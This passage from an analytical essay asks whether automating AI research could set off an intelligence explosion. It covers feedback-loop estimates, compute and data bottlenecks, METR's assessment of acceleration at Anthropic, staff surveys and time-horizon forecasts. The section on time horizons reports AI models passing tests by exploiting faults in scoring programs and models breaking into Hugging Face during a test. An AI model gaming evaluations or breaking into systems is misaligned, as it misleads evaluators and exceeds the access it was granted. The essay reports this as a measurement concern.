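| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.39 | 32 months |

Jones's limit therefore weakens the 17-month figure more than it weakens the claim that r is above 1. That claim depends on data quality and on several frictions that could slow the loop.

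### Diminishing returns

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists found that many fields, including agriculture, drug development and computer chips, need ever more research to keep up the same rate of progress. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more work than the last.

Estimates of r already account for this through β. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress accelerates because the AI workforce grows along with efficiency. Better seeds do not produce more plant breeders, so the older fields had to hire more people to offset the growing difficulty.

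*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a newer analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded from a model of the feedback loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But that finding alone means only that β is above zero, as it is in Chan and colleagues' example. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

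That workforce could be equivalent to 20 million human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

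Nobody knows how productive so many AI researchers would be. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert expects more repetition and loss as companies add agents and compute. If so, λ would fall as the workforce grew, and estimates based on far fewer human researchers would be too optimistic. Economists originally used Jones's equation for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. A jump from thousands of researchers to millions is far outside that range.

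### Compute and data

Researchers usually have to train models to test an idea, and this takes compute. If 20 million AI researchers shared one company's computers, they might spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this would slow them depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if, for example, more careful planning can make up for fewer experiments. They are complements if extra researchers add little without extra compute, just as a tenth baker adds little to a bakery with one oven.

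In a 2025 paper, Whitfill and Wu tried to determine whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements in AI research. Ho and Whitfill report that the answer depended on how large experiments need to be. Labour and compute appear to be substitutes if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but very strong complements if useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs.

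The second assumption changes what counts as growth in compute. If a company acquires ten times as much compute but its largest training run also becomes ten times as big, it can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more at the frontier than before. More efficient algorithms do not solve this problem on their own because, as Chan and colleagues explain, they make experiments and training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

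Chan and colleagues read the limited data as showing that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with frontier training runs. It is unclear whether they must. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at a much larger scale, but they can already extrapolate from very small models and might get better at it.

Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, a Cobb-Douglas function, in which extra labour always helps but compute keeps its weight of about two thirds. If compute stays fixed while the AI workforce grows, only the remaining third contributes to the feedback, so every estimate of r must be divided by three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and even the top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months is based on the uncorrected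 estimates. Whether to apply this correction matters more than the dispute over λ, because it determines whether progress accelerates at all.

If labour and compute complement each other more strongly, the gain from extra labour has a fixed limit. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a formula in which ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. At a ρ of −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold (2^5, or 32, if labour and compute have equal weight). With the same weights, the limit at a ρ of −1 would be 2-fold. A 30-fold speed-up would still produce a year's worth of progress in 12 days, so this limit does not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ.

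One reply is that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. This is good evidence against strong complementarity between labour and compute in general, but weaker evidence against a shortage of frontier-scale experiments, because frontier runs grew over the same period.

The estimates of r may also be too high because they come from years in which compute grew quickly. Some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when training uses a lot of compute. Part of the progress attributed to research may therefore have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues accept that r would be lower if compute stopped growing or grew slowly. They also list omissions that could make it higher, such as improvements that developers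 make after the main training run.

Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have partly replaced it with synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains that this works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can produce many answers and keep only those that pass a check. AI research offers similar feedback, because an agent can change a program and measure the result. Biology often requires slower and more expensive physical tests. The loop might therefore produce systems that excel at AI research without advancing as quickly in other fields.

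Experiments could reduce some of this uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and comparing how much they discover. They doubt that experiments would settle the whole debate, partly because tests at the frontier are expensive. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic. It argues that tests in the next year or two would involve AI systems that cannot yet complete the whole research loop, so the tests would show diminishing returns even if later systems did not face them. This objection to testing AI agents has less force against an experiment on how human researchers cope with scarce compute.

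### Human tasks and slow steps

Tasks that AI cannot do could limit how much it speeds up research. Suppose that AI speeds up 90% of research work a hundredfold, while people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace. Research then becomes only about nine times as fast. For it to become 50 times as fast, AI would have to do 99% of the work. The last few percent might include research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

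A July 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, studies this problem mathematically. Chan and colleagues summarise its result as showing that an explosion can occur despite such bottlenecks if the automation of research advances quickly enough. The result concerns automation in both software and hardware, so it does not show that software alone would be enough. It also shows only what is possible in principle, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that data are lacking on which tasks will remain difficult and how much they would slow progress.

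Hardware improvements could help a software loop that is too weak by itself. Forethought describes chip technology and chip production loops that would supply more compute, though more slowly than software changes take effect.

Some steps in AI research take time however many researchers are available. Training runs for the most advanced models, for example, can last three months or more. Ord and Li and colleagues found that a fixed minimum delay prevents singular growth, though progress could still become extremely fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues, however, that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, and that training runs could become steadily shorter.

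This is plausible, but it involves a trade-off. If efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. The developer can also keep improving one model after its main training run, which avoids the wait for a new one. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

The growth equation does not limit how much research can happen at once. With infinitely many researchers, it would allow infinite progress within five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of software limits how much a sudden influx of researchers can achieve. This model is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill point out that it is harder to estimate.

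### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of r apply to fully automated research. While people still do part of the work, whether AI research accelerates itself depends on how much a better model speeds up research on the next one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI research can accelerate itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into a single score. In the paper's model, better AI makes research more productive, but further improvements become harder to find. The paper calculates that each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15% for AI progress to accelerate without more people or compute. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, it estimates that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding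 agents.

The gap grows as models improve. A model that scores ten points higher makes research about four times as productive if each point raises productivity by 15%, and about 2.4 times if each point raises it by 9%.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, which can be compared with r. Both numbers measure the strength of the feedback relative to the strength needed to offset the growing difficulty of research, so the threshold for each is 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this kind of ratio a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. The figure of 0.6 does not necessarily contradict the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, because AI does only part of the research today. Whitfill worked on both calculations.

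The 9% is a rough figure. Engineers may write code much faster while their experiments take as long as before, so reports about their work cover only part of the research process. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, call its calibration "very loose" and "meant to be a first draft" in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. They add that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

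Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing. It would have to rise from 9% to 15% to reach their threshold. Chan and colleagues cite this work and think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Even if systems cross it, the acceleration might not last, because a shortage of compute, data or human judgement could weaken the loop again.

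The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. This puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale where 1 is the threshold, compared with 0.6 for Cunningham and colleagues.

The difference matters even though both results are below 1. At a strength of 0.6, an improvement leads to a second one 60% as large, then a third 36% as large, and so on:

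1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

The feedback therefore multiplies the initial improvement by 2.5 in the end. With Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, the multiplier would be between 1.11 and 1.25, so self-improvement would add at most a quarter to the initial improvement.

Naam is sceptical partly because records from OpenAI show that its models can reliably complete only short research tasks without help. He also argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up, and continued acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money. He sees no sign that AI progress as a whole has begun to accelerate.

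The first reason shows that research is not close to full automation, but it is weaker evidence about how strong the loop is, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a working day. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that a loop can cross the threshold before progress noticeably speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without crossing it, so the absence of visible acceleration is not decisive either. Naam's argument about diminishing returns is stronger, and it points the same way as the work of Cunningham and colleagues. Naam also accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

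Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic but presents two arguments against it. METR guesses, partly from data that are not public, that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He expects the same persistence and broad knowledge to uncover many overlooked improvements in AI.

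Patel's comparison is reasonable for improvements that a program can check quickly and cheaply, but less convincing for ideas that researchers can test only in a large training run. A computer can check a formal proof without building anything, whereas researchers may need weeks of expensive compute to find out whether a promising change to a frontier model works.

Better data could narrow the range of 0.1 to 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

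## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the data that could show whether AI is speeding up its own development, and outsiders rarely see it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The companies also publish their own figures on AI-written code, the share of research that AI leads, and how often AI agents complete real research tasks. Some of these figures suggest a much larger effect than METR found, and others a much smaller one.

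### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

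The main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more programming and more multi-step tasks for AI agents, while Epoch's gives more weight to advanced mathematics.

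METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the old trend was about 15 points a year.

The confidence interval applies to one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR anything from 1.1, hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to tests than its competitors do. Overall, METR thinks a doubling is likely but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown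 calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements about the result.

The estimate also relies on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

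Without the unreleased models, one could argue that progress jumped once in 2026, with the larger Claude Mythos family of models, and otherwise continued at the same pace. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well. If so, part of the apparent doubling came from the move to a larger family of models, and Anthropic could not count on such a gain every year.

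Even a reliable figure for the AECI would cover only part of what AI researchers do, because the index consists of well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Research taste is much harder to test, and METR is less sure how far its result applies to less clearly specified work. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration, but it also saw evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

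### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR could not observe what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, so it had to infer AI's contribution. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may have kept growing, but growth at an unchanged rate would not explain why scores began to rise faster. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

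This kind of inference depends on whether the researchers have considered every other cause. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the baseline too low. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the present pace of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast.

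The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. The best scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. The faster rise came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first change, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The second change could therefore be the same gain from reasoning training, which reached Anthropic a year later.

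This serious objection would explain why each company sped up once, and it agrees with METR's own view of late 2025. It is weaker against METR's claim about October 2026, because METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and compute that nostalgebraist did not. The two explanations also imply different trends. A new training method could raise the rate of progress once and then leave it constant, whereas help from AI should keep raising the rate as the AI improves. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but it cites them only as a reason its estimate might be too low.

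Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to its catching up with competitors. He cites Garicano and Imas, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. Their result is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a company can also spend more on researchers, experiments and data.

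METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration. It saw no evidence that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the view that scarce compute would stall automated research. But METR's view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. A doubled pace also doesn't by itself mean that Anthropic has reached the threshold for a runaway loop.

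### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it into one picture.

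Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that he shares many of METR's conclusions and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

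Naam considers the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and points out that OpenAI has published more detailed data. McCandlish's argument is convincing for specific research methods but weaker for totals such as headcount or overall rates of improvement, which would be less useful to competitors and more useful to sceptical readers.

Anthropic has reasons to want either a high or a low result. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. But Anthropic's safety policy contains warning thresholds for automated research, which gives it a reason to prefer a low estimate.

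### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had described a smaller effect in its public risk report in August 2026, writing that AI had already sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. A test saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure further improvement.

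METR also read a private version of the August report. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

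METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and thinks the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic's next estimate, in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

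Anthropic could have been right in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, and METR could also be right that the overall pace had doubled by October. METR's doubling covers all causes, whereas Anthropic's statement was about the effect of AI. If scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the additional 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which is still below 2. METR's data also include two models that finished training after mid-August.

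They do disagree about how to present an estimate that falls just below a threshold when the uncertainty is many times larger than the gap. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the report as her colleagues' work, reads Anthropic's policy as setting a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" and believes the company has crossed it. Nobody can establish this from the published numbers, because the plausible range is 1.3 to 3.

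### Why eight times as much code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's best-known figures concern computer code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software. In the second quarter of 2026, the average engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in the years before coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that in late 2025 Claude's code was still somewhat worse than human code.

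The increase could still reflect a large gain in research output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what an eightfold rise in lines of code would imply for research output if each line were as good and as concise as before. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output per researcher. Suppose, for example, that coding and all other research work matter equally, and that output is proportional to the square root of each. With eight times as much code and no change in the other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the code is so wordy that eight times as much is worth only four times the old amount, output doubles.

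Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post gives one reason for doubt. A team can test more ideas when code takes less effort to produce, but it may find good ones about as often as before. Most of the additional code would then be quick trials that engineers used to skip because they looked unpromising.

Doubling each researcher's output may not double the company's progress either. Suppose a team writes code for 10 experiments a week and has enough compute to run 15. If AI lets it write code for 40, it can still run only 15, so its research becomes 1.5 times as fast even though its code output has quadrupled. The team might choose its 15 experiments more carefully from the larger pool, which would help, but counting lines of code would not show by how much.

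Hours worked by AI agents are no better a measure. If ten agents each spend an hour on the same fault and an engineer keeps the best repair, the company has used ten agent hours to fix one fault. Hours may also rise just because agents have become cheap enough to use on marginal tasks.

Anthropic's internal tests avoid some of these problems because they have a fixed task and a measurable result. In one, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. These are large gains in skill, but a 52-fold speedup on a test program doesn't make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast,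 since engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from code that costs so much to run. Nobody outside the company has audited the figures.

### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, which Anthropic classes as AL4. The percentage is a more direct measure of who does the research than a count of lines of code.

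However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model that overrated AI contributions would inflate the result. The share also isn't the same as the speedup. If the 26% were a share of human working time and Claude took over all of it, staff could spend all their time on the remaining 74%, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The speedup would be smaller if some of Claude's work went into projects that nobody would otherwise have done.

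Delegation on this scale would therefore not double the pace by itself. Most of the effect METR inferred would have to come from Claude helping with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### What employees report

Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's estimate for the company. The Decoder describes a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, and The Indian Express covers METR's account of more recent polls on the company's internal Slack. METR also published its own survey of technical workers in May (METR, 2026). The table compares the answers.

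| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by METR | Published May 2026 | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times as high |
| Technical workers surveyed by METR | Published May 2026 | Speed of their work | 3 times as fast |
| Anthropic employees with Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Output | 4 times as high |
| Anthropic employees with Mythos 5 | A few months before October 2026 | Productivity | About 6 times as high |
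| Anthropic employees with the best internal model | October 2026 | Productivity | About 12 times as high |

The gap between speed and value in METR's survey helps explain why such answers tend to be too high. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken 12 hours by hand. The work was 12 times as fast, but without AI the engineer might never have made the chart, because it was not worth 12 hours. People may also think first of the tasks where AI helped most and forget meetings, waiting and failed attempts.

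Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details about the March survey, such as how the question was worded and how long people took to answer. Anthropic itself thinks the fourfold figure is somewhat too high. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the size and framing of a staff survey, noting that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It treats the Slack polls, which employees answered with little effort, as very weak evidence.

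Surveys are more useful for trends than for levels. In METR's survey, people answered the same question about two dates, estimating the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If they exaggerated by a similar amount for both dates, the rise is real even though both numbers are too high. But they gave the 2025 estimate from memory a year later, so the trend is uncertain too. None of the surveys can show how fast Anthropic as a whole was improving its models.

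### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI measured the achievement itself. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks.

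The same post included monthly data on how often AI systems completed real tasks of different lengths inside OpenAI, and the company extended the series in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period. From these data, Naam estimated the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks from researchers and for faults in the tools the AI used.

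Naam's figure can be consistent with the description of AI as an intern that handles tasks of several days. The figure measures how reliably AI finishes a task, while an intern may need many corrections and still complete a long project. Suppose a job consists of eight 16-minute tasks, a little over two hours in all, and AI succeeds at each of them 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes all eight without a mistake only 17% of the time (0.8^8). With a researcher correcting the failures, the job could still take less time than doing it by hand.

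Naam contrasts the 16 minutes with the task lengths that forecasters infer from benchmark scores, which are about 33 times as long at the same success rate. Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR measures its benchmark tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take an outsider as long as two hours and 40 minutes. That would explain a large part of the gap, and the messiness of real work probably explains some of the rest.

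Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. This is good evidence that benchmark results don't directly measure autonomous research. It is weaker evidence about the models' underlying skill, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. As AI improves, they may give it harder and vaguer tasks of the same nominal length, which would hold the success rate down.

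The OpenAI data do not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because they come from a different company and measure what AI can finish reliably, whereas METR estimated how fast people and AI together were improving models. However, slow growth in autonomy makes it less likely that AI will soon replace the people who direct the research.

An independent experiment points to the same weakness. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

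Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be especially critical of rival work on their own question. The models are also older than the unreleased ones in METR's analysis. Still, the agents could do the part of research that lines of code and automated tests measure best, but failed to produce findings that experts in the subject would accept.

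## Forecasts extrapolated from AI test results

Forecasters who expect superhuman AI within a few years usually extend a trend in AI test results. The best-known chart of such results, from METR, shows how long a task AI systems can complete. That length has grown at a fairly regular pace for years, but the dates forecast from it have shifted both earlier and later, partly because of new results and partly because forecasters changed their assumptions.

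### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Where nobody has done a task, METR estimates the time.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
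3. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50% time horizon and k a measure of how steeply success falls. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and 63 minutes at 80%. These two points give a k of about 0.53. On the same curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time only at tasks of up to 14 minutes.

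The hours describe the task, not how long the AI system works on it. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish or fail a 12-hour task in a few minutes.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, a figure METR revised down from its first estimate. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a lower limit of 16 hours, because the tests contained too few longer tasks to measure a higher value.

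METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. The report's title ends with the remark that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

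### When would AI complete a month-long task?

The answer depends mostly on the doubling time. In METR's original data, published in March 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, which gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Five months earlier, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had found a smaller drop, from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November 2026.

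The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

If a month-long task takes a person 160 hours (four 40-hour weeks), the horizon has to grow tenfold from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026, which takes 3.32 doublings. At seven months per doubling, it would reach 160 hours in about 23 months, in March 2028. At 89 days per doubling, it would get there in less than ten months, in January 2027.

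The table shows the same calculation from two other starting points, four hours and 40 hours. The four hours are Naam's figure for Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success. The 40 hours are GPT-6 Astra's working week, counted from the start of its release in September.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date at 89 days each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, April 2026 | 3.3 | January 2027 | March 2028 |
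| 4 hours at 80% success, April 2026 | 5.3 | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, September 2026 | 2 | February 2027 | November 2027 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore delays the date by six months on the fast trend and by 14 months on the slow one. Even 80% is a low standard for a month of unsupervised work, since few employers would accept one failed project in five.

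Astra's result fits the faster trend better. If the horizon had doubled only every seven months from 16 hours in April, it would not have reached 40 hours until January 2027. The comparison is rough, though, because METR changed the tasks between the two measurements and 16 hours was a lower limit.

### What the time horizon leaves out

Long tasks are expensive to test on people. The January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. As a result, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. An error of that size shifts the forecast date for AI completing a month-long task by only about three and a half months if the horizon doubles every 89 days. An error in the doubling time affects forecasts more, and METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

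Cheating can distort the result much more. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of 16 hours each, solves five honestly and passes two more by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. If the evaluators count those two as failures, its success rate is 50% and its horizon is 16 hours. If they count them as successes, the rate is 70%, and a curve as steep as the one for Opus 4.6 puts the horizon at about 80 hours, five times as long. The models that broke into Hugging Face during a test showed how far AI systems may go for a high score, so this problem will probably grow.

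The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work, because a program usually has to score the answers. METR's November report included some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by these results.

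Data on real work suggest a much lower level of ability but, at some success rates, similar growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update of its earlier post, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical tasks in these groups take three and six hours, a curve like METR's gives a 50% horizon of two to three hours in October, about a seventeenth of a working week. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's times are for its own specialists, who are faster than outsiders.

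On the same curve, the length of task at which the agents succeed 35% of the time grew from about 1.7 hours in March to six hours in October, doubling a little faster than every four months, close to METR's rate. Naam found much slower growth in OpenAI's data at 80% success. Both can be true if agents are quickly getting better at occasionally finishing long tasks but only slowly becoming reliable at short ones. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed the tasks they give the agents. These figures are averages, and success varied widely by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the software that runs finished models.

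### The Epoch index and saturated benchmarks

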